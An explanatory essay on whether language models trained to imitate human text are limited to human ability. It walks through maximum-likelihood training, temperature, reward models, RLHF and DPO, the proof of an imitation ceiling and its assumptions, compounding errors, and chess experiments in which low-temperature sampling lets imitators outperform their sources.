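# Does Training on Human Text Limit a Language Model to Human Ability, and When Can Training on Human Judgements Go Further?

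## How language models learn from human text and from human judgements

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers first train it to predict an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. They then train it on a smaller, more targeted set of data, such as examples of a person doing a task well or people's judgements of the model's output. ChatGPT and its rivals were trained using some version of this process.

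Many researchers have argued that a model trained on human writing can at best match the writers, and that training on human judgements removes this limit. Whether they are right depends on how each kind of training affects the model's probabilities, and the mathematics is fairly simple.

A single forum post can illustrate how language models learn from both human text and human judgements. *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an OpenAI paper (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), includes a Reddit post by a 20-year-old man who has his first ever date the next day. He will pick the girl up and they will cycle half an hour to the beach, but he has no idea what happens after that and asks whether he should bring something. Reddit users often add their own summary to a long post, under the label "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). His began: "First date after 3 years in a relationship,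 going to the beach, terrified." The model's task is to write such a summary from the post alone.

### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Learning" may be one token, or two ("learn" and "-ing"). Meta's Llama 3 model has a vocabulary of 128,000 of them, according to Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial on these methods. At each position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole summary is the product of these steps:

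P(summary | post) = P(token 1 | post) × P(token 2 | post, token 1) × P(token 3 | post, tokens 1–2) × …

Training means changing the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that this product comes out higher for text that people really wrote. Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so practitioners take the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum, and flip the sign to get a quantity to minimise. This is the log-likelihood loss (many papers call it cross-entropy):

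loss = −[log P(token 1 | …) + log P(token 2 | …) + …]

The token that came next adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, 4.6 if the model gave it 0.01, and nothing if the model gave it 1. Maximum-likelihood training means adjusting a model to make this loss as small as possible.

Suppose many people reached the same point in the same summary, and 60% wrote "beach" next while 40% wrote "sea". A model that gives "beach" probability q and "sea" probability 1 − q has an average loss of −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q). This loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.98 at q = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.67, when q = 0.6, the share of people who wrote "beach". A model that put nearly all its probability on the more common word would therefore do badly, because its loss would be very large whenever someone wrote "sea".

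The same holds for any number of words. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) proves that the true next-word distribution minimises the loss. This is because the average loss equals a constant plus the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the true distribution and the model's. The constant is the unpredictability of the writers, 0.67 in the example, and no model can remove it. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. It is 0.31 for the model with q = 0.9, and zero only when the two distributions are the same. With unlimited data, a model flexible enough to reach the minimum therefore gives each continuation the probability that people gave it.

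*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) points out that this property lets us read the model's probabilities as frequencies, provided the training data represent the task. The property is less useful for other purposes. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. We want a model to know about the misconception but not to assert it half of the time.

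Training moves a model's distribution towards that of its data, but no actual model matches it exactly. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) defines the target as the number of times a token followed a given context in the training text, divided by the number of times the context occurred. This ratio is informative for a short common phrase but useless for the full text of the beach post, which presumably occurs once, followed by one summary, so that summary gets a probability of 1. Models are useful because they carry patterns over from similar contexts, so their probabilities are estimates of what people in general would write there. Zeng and colleagues also note that training cannot reach the exact minimum for networks of this type.

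### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Pretraining applies this procedure to general text. The summarisation models of Stiennon and colleagues were pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens of web pages, books and Wikipedia, and Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens. A pretrained model given the beach post may well produce a summary, but it may equally produce three more paragraphs of worry or a stranger's reply, because all of these follow such posts on the web. To get summaries from such models, Stiennon and colleagues had to fill the input with other posts and good summaries of them, then add the post to be summarised at the end.

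Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains the model to do the task by default. A demonstration is an output that a person wrote to show how the task is done. Here, the demonstrations were the posters' own summaries. The team started with about 3 million Reddit posts and kept 123,169, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They then trained the pretrained model to predict each summary from its post, using the same loss as in pretraining. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers use smaller batches and smaller updates at this stage, and they usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the loss so that the model is trained only to predict the answer. After this stage, the model summarizes the beach post in the poster's own voice, mentioning a date with a girl "I met a few days ago" and asking what to bring.

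Pretraining and fine-tuning on demonstrations both train a model to imitate, in the sense that each moves the model's distribution towards that of a group of human writers. Pretraining uses text from everyone whose writing the developers collected, while fine-tuning uses the work of the people who wrote the demonstrations. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs have long called the second procedure behavioural cloning. Many fine-tuning sets now consist largely of text that other models wrote. Lambert describes the roughly one million examples used to fine-tune the open model Tülu 3 as primarily synthetic, with stronger models such as GPT-4o among the writers. The claim that imitation limits a model to human ability concerns the older arrangement, in which people wrote the outputs.

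### Sampling and temperature

A trained model gives probabilities, and somebody still has to turn them into text. The standard way is to draw one token at random according to the probabilities, append it, and repeat. A setting called the temperature, T, changes the odds of the draw: the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Say the summary so far reads "First date tomorrow, we are", and the model (with invented numbers) allows three continuations:

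| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| going | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| cycling | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| walking | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's distribution unchanged. At 0.5, the probabilities are squared (0.36, 0.09 and 0.01), and dividing them by their sum, 0.46, gives the middle column. Near 0, the model almost always picks the most likely token. Temperature adjusts probabilities without measuring quality. "Cycling" tells a reader more about this particular date, but at a low temperature the model almost never picks it, because fewer people would have written it.

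Temperature matters when comparing models with people, because the same model can produce quite different text at different temperatures. Stiennon and colleagues used temperature 0 for every model in their final evaluations. In long outputs, errors accumulate, so the text becomes more random and worse as it goes on. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, 2025) treats this problem as fundamental to models that write one token at a time. The usual remedy is truncation, which discards the least likely tokens before each draw but makes the text somewhat less varied.

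### Collecting comparisons

Preference-based training starts with a model that can already do the task to some extent, and then uses people's judgements. In each comparison, a judge sees the post and two candidate summaries and picks the better one. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the candidates came from several sources, including the current model, earlier versions of it and the posters' own summaries, so a judge might compare the line about being "terrified" with the fine-tuned model's attempt.

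Much of the team's work went into making the judgements reliable. They hired judges through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, trained them, and kept those who were quick enough and agreed with the researchers often enough. The instructions defined a good summary as a shorter text that keeps the essence of the original, and ranked faithfulness and clarity above brevity and style. Judges wrote down what they took each summary to mean before reading the post, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have cleared up. For example, the real summary of the beach post, read on its own, suggests a man newly out of a long relationship, but the post says that this is his first date ever. The judges then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The published dataset contains 64,832 comparisons.

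### Fitting a reward model

People cannot judge millions of outputs during training, so developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to score outputs in their place. The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. Developers add a small output layer that produces a single number instead of token probabilities. Given a post x and a summary y, the model returns a score r(x, y).

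To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcomes of paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each summary has a 50% chance of winning the comparison. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues set out one way to derive the formula, which assumes that a judge perceives the true worth of each summary plus a random error and picks the summary with the larger total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), the chance of picking A is exactly the expression above.

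The loss for one comparison is then

loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the reward model scores the preferred summary 2 points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred summary 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training raises that summary's score relative to the other's. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every summary of the beach post would not change it. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

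The formula assumes that a single scale of quality lies behind everyone's choices. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) call this assumption unreasonable when the data come from many judges, as they must in large datasets. They still use it for most of their analysis, as does nearly everyone in the field.

### Raising the score without drifting too far

In the last step, the language model trains against the reward model. The language model writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make summaries that score higher than expected more likely and others less likely. Training by trial and numerical reward is called reinforcement learning, and the whole pipeline is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The summarisation project used proximal policy optimisation (PPO),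 a common algorithm that keeps each update small. This step uses no human-written summaries, so the team could draw on a larger pool of 287,790 posts, including many whose own summaries it had thrown out as too short or too long.

Left to itself, this process would chase the reward model's mistakes as readily as its insights (the trouble known as over-optimisation). So the quantity that the algorithm maximises includes a penalty:

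reward = r(x, y) − β log[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)]

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the summary, P₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's own outputs, the logarithm is again a KL divergence, this time between the model in training and the starting model. The direction is the reverse of that in imitation, where the average is over human text. Imitation penalizes the model for giving too little probability to something people wrote, while this term penalizes it for producing text that the starting model would hardly ever have produced.

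Stiennon and colleagues used a penalty weight of β = 0.05. If training makes each token in a 40-token summary 1.5 times as likely, the whole summary becomes about 11 million times as likely. The natural logarithm of that is 16.2, and multiplying by β gives a penalty of 0.81. A score lead of that size would raise a summary's chance of winning a comparison from 50% to roughly 69%. The penalty is therefore mild, and it allows very large changes in probability where the score justifies them. Stiennon and colleagues include it to stop the model from collapsing onto a single way of answering and to keep the outputs close to the sort of text on which the reward model learned to score. The best trade-off between score and penalty has an exact solution, which multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

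After this training, the model's summary of the beach post mentions that the date is his first ever, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous and excited. (The team picked the post for its brevity, and one example proves nothing.)

The same last step works with any score. Lambert lists reinforcement learning on checkable rewards as a third main method in current practice, alongside fine-tuning and preference training. It replaces the judges' opinion with an automatic test, such as a proof checker or a unit test. Leading developers now run many rounds of all three.

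### Best-of-n and direct preference optimisation

A reward model is useful even without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw n summaries of the beach post from the fine-tuned model, at a temperature high enough for them to differ, and keep the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, but it requires more computation at use instead of in training, because every answer takes n attempts. To keep the benefit without repeated sampling, developers can fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring summaries with the ordinary log-likelihood loss, a variant Lambert calls rejection sampling.

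Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It exploits the exact form of the best trade-off. If one knows how the best model's probabilities depend on the scores, one can run the formula backwards and read the scores off the probabilities. The score of a summary comes out as β log[P(y | x) / P₀(y | x)], plus a term that depends only on the post and so cancels when two summaries of it meet. Put into the Bradley–Terry loss, this gives

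loss = −log σ(β log[P(preferred) / P₀(preferred)] − β log[P(rejected) / P₀(rejected)])

At the start, P equals P₀, so both summaries in every pair are treated as equally likely to be preferred. Each update then makes the preferred summary more likely relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implied scores put in the wrong order. The model writes nothing during this training. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classes DPO in its usual form as off-policy, like fine-tuning on demonstrations, because it learns from a fixed set of text that came from elsewhere. RLHF is on-policy because the model learns from text it has just written.

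### Maximum likelihood on both sides

Training on preferences also uses maximum likelihood, though the two are often contrasted. The Bradley–Terry loss is a log-likelihood loss, so fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the judges' choices most probable. DPO does the same with scores computed from the language model. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same model under idealised conditions (exact optimisation, and a reward model and a language model that can express the same set of scores).

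An imitator is trained to maximise the probability of the summaries that people wrote, and then sampled. Preference-based training instead fits a reward model by maximising the probability of the judges' choices, and then trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score. A perfectly fitted reward model would reproduce how often judges choose one summary over another, including their mistakes, much as a perfect imitator would reproduce how often posters write "beach". But the summary with the highest score need not be one that any poster wrote.

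## The argument that an imitator cannot outperform its sources

Several teams said they adopted preference-based training because they expected a model that only imitates people to do no better than those people. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web. They started from about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same text-only browser, and wrote that training on these alone "is unlikely to lead far beyond human performance". They reasoned that if judges compare an imitator's answers with the demonstrators' own, the imitator should win about half the time at best. A model that wins more often has presumably gained something from human feedback. They allowed that an imitator might still pass 50% "by producing a less noisy policy", meaning one that makes fewer random slips than the people it copies.

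In *LLAMA 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta put the limit higher. Many of them had preferred demonstrations to reinforcement learning when the project began, but they came to think that a model fine-tuned on demonstrations written by human annotators is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". In *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) argue similarly that fine-tuning a machine translation model on reference translations "inherently caps model performance at the quality level of the training data". They add that this level is lower than people assume because many human references are flawed.

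In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) set a much higher limit again for pretrained models, at "tasks theoretically performable by some conceivable human or group of humans". Their reason is also different. They want to use a very capable text predictor safely, and they worry that asking it for superhuman work would lead it to predict what a dangerous AI system would write. They therefore propose asking only for text that humans might have produced. They chose this limit for safety and do not argue that prediction itself stops at human ability. Their worry makes sense only if a predictor can exceed human ability.

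The claim still appears in recent work. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, warns that imitation "inherits a ceiling", because the model can at most match the expert it copies. Researchers who train robots and game-playing programs say the same of their own methods. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a performance "ceiling" that remains "even with perfect imitation". The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) is more cautious, saying that the learner "is not in general intended to outperform the expert", which leaves open whether it might do so by accident.

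### Four meanings of "human level"

These statements put different limits on what an imitator can do. Suppose two people, Anna and Ben, take a quiz with 50 history questions and 50 science questions, and their answers make up a model's training data. Anna can answer 70 of the questions and Ben can answer 50, including 35 that Anna can also answer, so together they can answer 85. Each of them guesses wrong on the questions they can't answer.

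| Meaning of "human level" | Score on the quiz |
|---|---|
| The average source | 60 |
| The best single source | 70 |
| The sources' pooled knowledge | 85 |
| Anything a person could write | up to 100 |

Nakano and colleagues' 50% mark refers to the average source, since a model that wins half its comparisons is about as good as a typical demonstrator. Touvron and colleagues refer to the best single source. Xu and colleagues' "quality level of the training data" most naturally means the average, though they do not say so. When there is only one expert, as in much of the work on robots, the average and the best source are the same.

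None of these authors sets the ceiling at the pooled knowledge of all the sources, but that ceiling matters a great deal for models trained on the web. Doctors, lawyers and chemists all contributed to the training text, and no single person has read more than a small fraction of it. A model could beat every individual on a broad enough quiz by giving only answers that at least one of its sources already knew. Whether to call that superhuman is partly a matter of taste. The result would refute a ceiling at the best single source, but not one at pooled knowledge.

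Taken literally, "anything a person could write" sets no limit, because a person can type any string of characters, including a proof they don't understand. Hubinger and colleagues make the limit meaningful by defining a "max human" level, as opposed to a "median human" one, which covers whatever a group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time. They suggest five years. Even then, the limit is very hard to test, because nobody can compare a model's work with what such a group would produce.

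Under any of the four meanings, a model's typical outputs may not show all the ability it has. A perfect imitator that receives the first half of a beginner's essay will write the second half at the beginner's level, errors included, because that is what usually follows. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the capabilities a model has from those that a given prompt or training method elicits.

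*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) provides some direct evidence of such a gap. The team trained networks to predict the next move in records of human chess games, using only the moves and final results. When they mapped one network's internal states, positions where the game was already decided fell in different regions from openings that were still level. The network had apparently learned something about who was winning. But its training did not require it to use that information to play the best move. Its task was to predict the move a person would play, and weak players often blunder in winning positions.

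The argument for the ceiling concerns typical outputs.

### The argument and its proof

Put as premises, it runs as follows.

1. Training makes the model's outputs follow the same distribution as the training data.
2. The training data are a mixture of outputs by human sources.
3. The average quality of a mixture is no higher than that of its best member.

So the average quality of the model's outputs is no higher than that of its best source.

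The first premise follows from the mathematics of the log-likelihood loss, which is lowest when the model gives each output the probability that people gave it. The second premise is true by definition if people wrote all the data. Zhang and colleagues prove the remaining step as Proposition 1 of a paper that is mostly about how imitators can outperform their sources.

In their set-up there are k sources. Given an input x, such as a question, source i writes output y with probability Pᵢ(y | x). To make the training data, someone draws an input, picks one of the k sources at random, and records what that source writes. The distribution of the data is then the plain average of the sources' distributions:

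P(y | x) = (1/k) × [P₁(y | x) + P₂(y | x) + … + P_k(y | x)]

With unlimited data and no restriction on its form, the model that minimises the loss is exactly this mixture. Now give every output a quality score r(x, y), which could be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let R stand for the average score over the test inputs and over the outputs that the model or source produces for them. An average over a mixture is the average of the averages, so

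R(model) = (1/k) × [R(source 1) + R(source 2) + … + R(source k)]

An average of several numbers can never exceed the largest of them. That completes the proof.

On the quiz, the imitator answers each question as Anna would half the time and as Ben would the other half. If both can answer, it is always right. If only one can, it is right half the time. Splitting the score by subject gives:

| | History (of 50) | Science (of 50) | Total |
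|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Ben | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Model that imitates both | 30 | 30 | 60 |

So sources who are right 70% and 50% of the time give a model that is right 60% of the time. The proof shows that the model equals the average source, which is more than the conclusion needs. The model can equal the best source only if all the sources are equally good. If the data had come from Anna and nine people like Ben, the model would be right 52% of the time, which fits Nakano and colleagues' expectation of 50% quite well. Touvron and colleagues' cap at the most skilled annotators is therefore generous, if the conditions of the proof hold.

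### What the proof assumes

The algebra is correct, so any disagreement must be about the conditions. Zhang and colleagues state most of these conditions, and real language models violate all of them to some degree.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can fit any distribution, but in practice most inputs are new. Zhang and colleagues point out that chess records are very unlikely to cover the possible positions after around the fifteenth move. When no source has faced a position, the data do not determine what the model should do. It has to generalize from similar positions, and the proposition does not establish whether its move will be better or worse than a human's.

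The proof also assumes that every source is equally likely to have written the answer to every input. The shares don't have to be equal, but they do have to stay the same from question to question. If Anna wrote 90% of all the answers and Ben 10%, the model would score 68, still below 70. But if Anna wrote all the history answers and Ben all the science answers, the imitator would score 45 + 35 = 80 and beat them both. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that unequal weighting might allow this and leave the analysis to later work. For web text, constant shares are probably the least realistic of the assumptions, since people tend to write about what they know.

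Prompts can also change which sources a model imitates. If the training text named its authors, a request for an answer "by Anna" would get Anna's 70 instead of the mixture's 60. Hubinger and colleagues' proposal relies mainly on choosing prompts that make the model predict a more capable writer. This effect of prompts explains how the same model can perform at the average of its sources on one prompt and near the best of them on another.

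The proposition applies to a model sampled at temperature 1. Near temperature 0, the quiz model would pick the most common answer to each question, and it would score 85 if Anna's and Ben's wrong guesses vary from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model can outperform its best source only at a lower temperature. The experiments that made the ceiling argument well known used temperatures below 1. Nakano and colleagues evaluated their models at 0.8, a value they had tuned with human judgements, and Stiennon and colleagues used 0, so strictly speaking the proposition does not apply to the imitators in either project.

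The result holds for any selection of test questions, however lopsided, as long as each question had some chance of appearing in training. It does not hold for questions of a kind that the data never contained. Zhang and colleagues note that studying how models combine skills or reason their way to something new would require dropping this assumption.

The argument also assumes that quality means the average score of a single output. The conclusion can change if the model may answer many times. If the quiz imitator is asked each question fifty times, it will almost certainly give the right answer at least once to every one of the 85 questions that Anna or Ben could answer, while Anna would still know only 70. The extra right answers are of little use until somebody can pick them out from the wrong ones, but they show how a model whose typical outputs are mediocre can also produce far better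 ones.

Under these conditions, the proposition shows only that a model that copies the distribution of human outputs, and does nothing else, matches the average quality of those outputs. It does not show that a model trained by imitation must perform at that level however people use it, although many of the quotations above read as if it did.

### Why real imitators may do worse

An imitator can also fall short of the average performance that the proposition implies. Stiennon and colleagues give three reasons why a model can assign high probability to human text without writing well.

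One problem is that the loss does not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones. Stiennon and colleagues give the examples of inventing facts, which is grave, and choosing the wrong synonym, which is trivial. Suppose everyone who summarises the post about the first date writes "beach" at a certain point, and a model puts 5% of its probability on "cinema" instead. That raises its average loss by 0.051. Suppose that at another point 60% of people write "scared" and 40% write "nervous", while the model gives these words 75% and 25%. That raises its average loss by 0.054. The first error gives the wrong place in one summary out of twenty, while a reader would not notice the second. Yet fixing the second error would lower the loss slightly more.

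A model with unlimited data and a perfect fit would make neither error. All real models have limited parameters and training, so they cannot match their data exactly, and the loss does not prioritize reducing the errors that people mind most.

Another reason is that the model learns from weak demonstrations as well as good ones. Touvron and colleagues observed that even proficient annotators vary a good deal in how they write, and that a fine-tuned model learns this whole range, "including, unfortunately, the tail-end of poorly executed annotation". Better training does not help, because the loss is lowest when the model is careless exactly as often as people are. If 5% of the demonstrations are careless, any judge would prefer a model that wrote careless summaries only 0.1% of the time to one that wrote them 5% of the time. But the preferred model's average loss would be 0.15 higher, which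 is nearly three times the increase from the "cinema" mistake.

The proposition already allows for this, because a source's careless work counts towards that source's average. But the average may then be a poor guide to what the same people can do. Mistakes that a demonstrator makes when tired lower the level that the model is trained to reach, even if the demonstrator would spot every one of them when rested.

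Stiennon and colleagues' remaining reason is that conditions differ between training and use. In training, the model predicts each token from text that a person wrote. When it writes a summary, it predicts each token from text that it has produced itself, including any mistakes. If a summary of the beach post opens by wrongly saying that the man has just broken up with his girlfriend, the rest of the summary has to continue from that error. The training data contain few examples of how to recover, because the people who wrote the text did not make that mistake.

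### How errors compound

Researchers in robotics had met this problem long before. A program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver sees only a car in the middle of the road. In use it drifts a little, arrives at a position that appears nowhere in the recordings, steers worse there, and drifts further. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let a task have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the imitator's chance of departing from the expert's action at a step, measured in the situations that the expert runs into. Then

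expected cost of the imitator ≤ expected cost of the expert + T²ε

A rough derivation shows where the square comes from. The chance that the imitator makes its first mistake at any particular step is at most ε. In the worst case it never recovers, and it receives the full penalty of 1 at that step and every later one. A first mistake at step one then adds a penalty of T, one at step two adds T − 1, and so on down to 1. Adding these up and multiplying by ε gives εT(T + 1)/2, which is never more than T²ε, so doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the worst-case penalty. Over 100 steps with ε = 0.001, the imitator would make 0.1 mistakes on average if no mistake led to others. The derivation allows an extra penalty of about 5, and the bound allows 10.

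In some tasks, one mistake does lead to many more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula, credited to Kääriäinen, for the expected number of mistakes in a sequence where each output depends on the one before. In this sequence, a single mistake makes every later output wrong until another mistake happens to correct the error. With the same 100 steps and error rate, the formula gives 4.7 expected mistakes, 47 times as many as if each error affected only its own step.

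Ross and colleagues also offered a remedy called DAgger. The imitator performs the task, an expert marks the right action for every situation it encountered, and the developers add these corrections to the data and train again. After enough rounds, the data cover the imitator's own mistakes. The gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros. For a language model, the equivalent would be to have people continue the model's own flawed drafts, which is far more expensive than collecting existing text.

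The T² bound limits only how much worse than the expert an imitator can be, so it does not prove that an imitator cannot outperform the expert, although the two ideas often appear together.

The bound may also be too pessimistic for language models. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, re-examined the problem for the log-likelihood loss. The older analysis counts wrong actions one step at a time. But the log-likelihood loss, summed over the steps of a demonstration, is the loss for the whole demonstration, so minimising it amounts to estimating the probabilities of whole sequences. Foster and colleagues therefore consider how often a run contains any departure from the expert. Such a run counts once, however many mistakes it contains, and can lose no more than its entire score.

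For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the highest possible score for a run, N is the number of candidate models that training chooses among, and n is the number of demonstrations. The number of steps does not appear. With a top score of 1, a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the imitator falls short of the expert by at most 0.014, whether a run lasts ten steps or ten thousand. (A real network has infinitely many possible settings, and the theory has an extension for that case.)

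The result requires that one of the candidates match the expert exactly and that the model use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. If the parameters differ between steps, there is more to learn in a longer task, and the dependence on length returns. If the score is added up step by step instead of given once for the whole run, R grows with length, and the shortfall grows in proportion.

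Human writers do not always write the same thing in the same situation, which weakens the guarantee. Foster and colleagues show that halving the shortfall may take four times as many demonstrations when experts vary, compared with twice as many when the expert is consistent. If the score also builds up step by step, the number of demonstrations required grows in the worst case with the square of the length, and no other way of learning from the expert avoids this. Length still makes no difference for something like a summary, which judges score as a whole.

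Their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They used reinforcement learning to train experts at a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider, then trained imitators on the experts' runs of varying length. The gap between imitators and experts did not grow with the length of the runs, and in Beamrider it shrank slightly. In small text-generation experiments, length also made little difference overall, though the team calls those results "more nuanced".

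The condition that matters most in practice is that some setting of the network matches the data exactly. This very likely fails for a network of limited size that has to fit all the text on the internet. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that errors can then compound again. The gap between the data and the model that training selects can be larger than the gap for the best available model by a factor that grows with the length of the text. (The gap here is the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical.) If the best available model has a gap of 0.0001, then on texts of 1,000 tokens training may select one with a gap on the order of 0.1.

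Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any training method that adds up a loss token by token has this weakness in the worst case. A different statistical procedure avoids it in principle but takes an impractical amount of computation. For one simple class of models, they also show, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that no efficient method can do much better. This partly supports the suspicion, which they attribute to Yann LeCun among others, that compounding errors fundamentally limit models that write one token at a time. But the worst case becomes milder as the fit improves, because the damage depends on the best model's gap multiplied by the length of the text. A network with a tenth of the gap could write texts ten times as long before the damage became as severe.

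## How a model trained only to imitate can outperform its sources

The proof that an imitator cannot beat its best source assumes that the model samples at temperature 1, that each source's share of the answers is the same for every question, and that the test questions are like those in the training data. If any of these assumptions fails, a model trained only to imitate people may outperform all of its sources. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen. In *skill denoising*, the sources' random errors cancel out. In *skill selection*, the model answers each question mostly as the people who know the subject would. In *skill generalisation*, it combines knowledge from different people to answer a question that none of them could answer.

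### Cancelling out random errors

Suppose a source answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise gives one of four wrong answers, each 10% of the time. At temperature 1, a perfect imitator is also right 60% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the software squares the probabilities, which gives 0.36 for the right answer and 0.01 for each wrong one. These sum to 0.40, so the model is right 90% of the time. Near temperature 0, it is almost always right. This works because the source gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

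| What the sources write | Right at temperature 1 | Right at 0.5 | Right near 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer 60%, four wrong answers at 10% each | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Right answer 30%, seven wrong answers at 10% each | 30% | 56% | 100% |
| Right answer 40%, one shared misconception 60% | 40% | 31% | 0% |

The middle row shows that sources who are wrong 70% of the time can still produce a model that is always right, provided their errors are spread out enough that no single wrong answer is as common as the right one.

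Zhang and colleagues describe low-temperature sampling as a majority vote among the sources. They prove that a low enough temperature makes the model outperform its best source if and only if always giving the most common answer would. This can happen even with a single source. Suppose an expert knows the best answer to every question but answers at random nine times out of ten. With ten possible answers, the right one still comes up 19% of the time and each wrong one only 9%, so a model imitating this expert would be perfect near temperature 0. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for several experts who each know a different part of a subject and guess at random on the rest, as long as the test covers at least two of the parts.

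In the last row of the table, 60% of the sources share a misconception. Lowering the temperature then makes the model worse, and near 0 the model repeats the misconception every time, because a vote removes only the errors on which people differ.

The vote is also over tokens, not meanings. Suppose 60% of writers give the right answer but begin it with three different words, each used by 20%, while the other 40% give a wrong answer and all begin with the same word. Near temperature 0, the model will start on the wrong answer. Denoising therefore suits chess moves and short factual answers better than essays, where people can express the same good idea in many ways.

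### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess, where ratings measure skill well. They used about a billion games from Lichess, an online chess site, and trained separate networks on games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each network had 50 million parameters and read the games as text, one character at a time, with no board or rules provided. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries. The team rated each network from 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels.

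At a temperature of 0.001, the networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1500 should take about 95% of the points against one rated 1000. At a temperature of 1, the networks did not outperform the players they learned from, as the proof predicts.

To find out where the improvement came from, the team used Stockfish to evaluate the moves in 100 games by the network trained only on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to just under 40%. But the gain was concentrated in a few positions, some of which gained more than 5 points. The network also chose Stockfish's top-rated move 30% of the time instead of 23%. This fits the idea of a vote. Weak players often play reasonably until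 they blunder at a critical moment, but if they blunder in different ways, the sound move is still the most common.

The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not exceed 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its sources were not diverse enough. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, they measured how widely the players' moves were spread over the legal options. The spread was largest in the games limited to 1000, smaller in those limited to 1300, and smallest in those limited to 1500. They interpret this to mean that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way. The stronger players would then all miss something that players at the next level see, so voting among them could not correct the mistake.

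The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. It comes from only three networks, and the measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. The two networks that improved also stopped at about the same rating, and the third did not exceed it either. This could reflect a limit in the networks themselves, because a small network that is not shown the board may have difficulty exceeding 1500 whatever data it is trained on.

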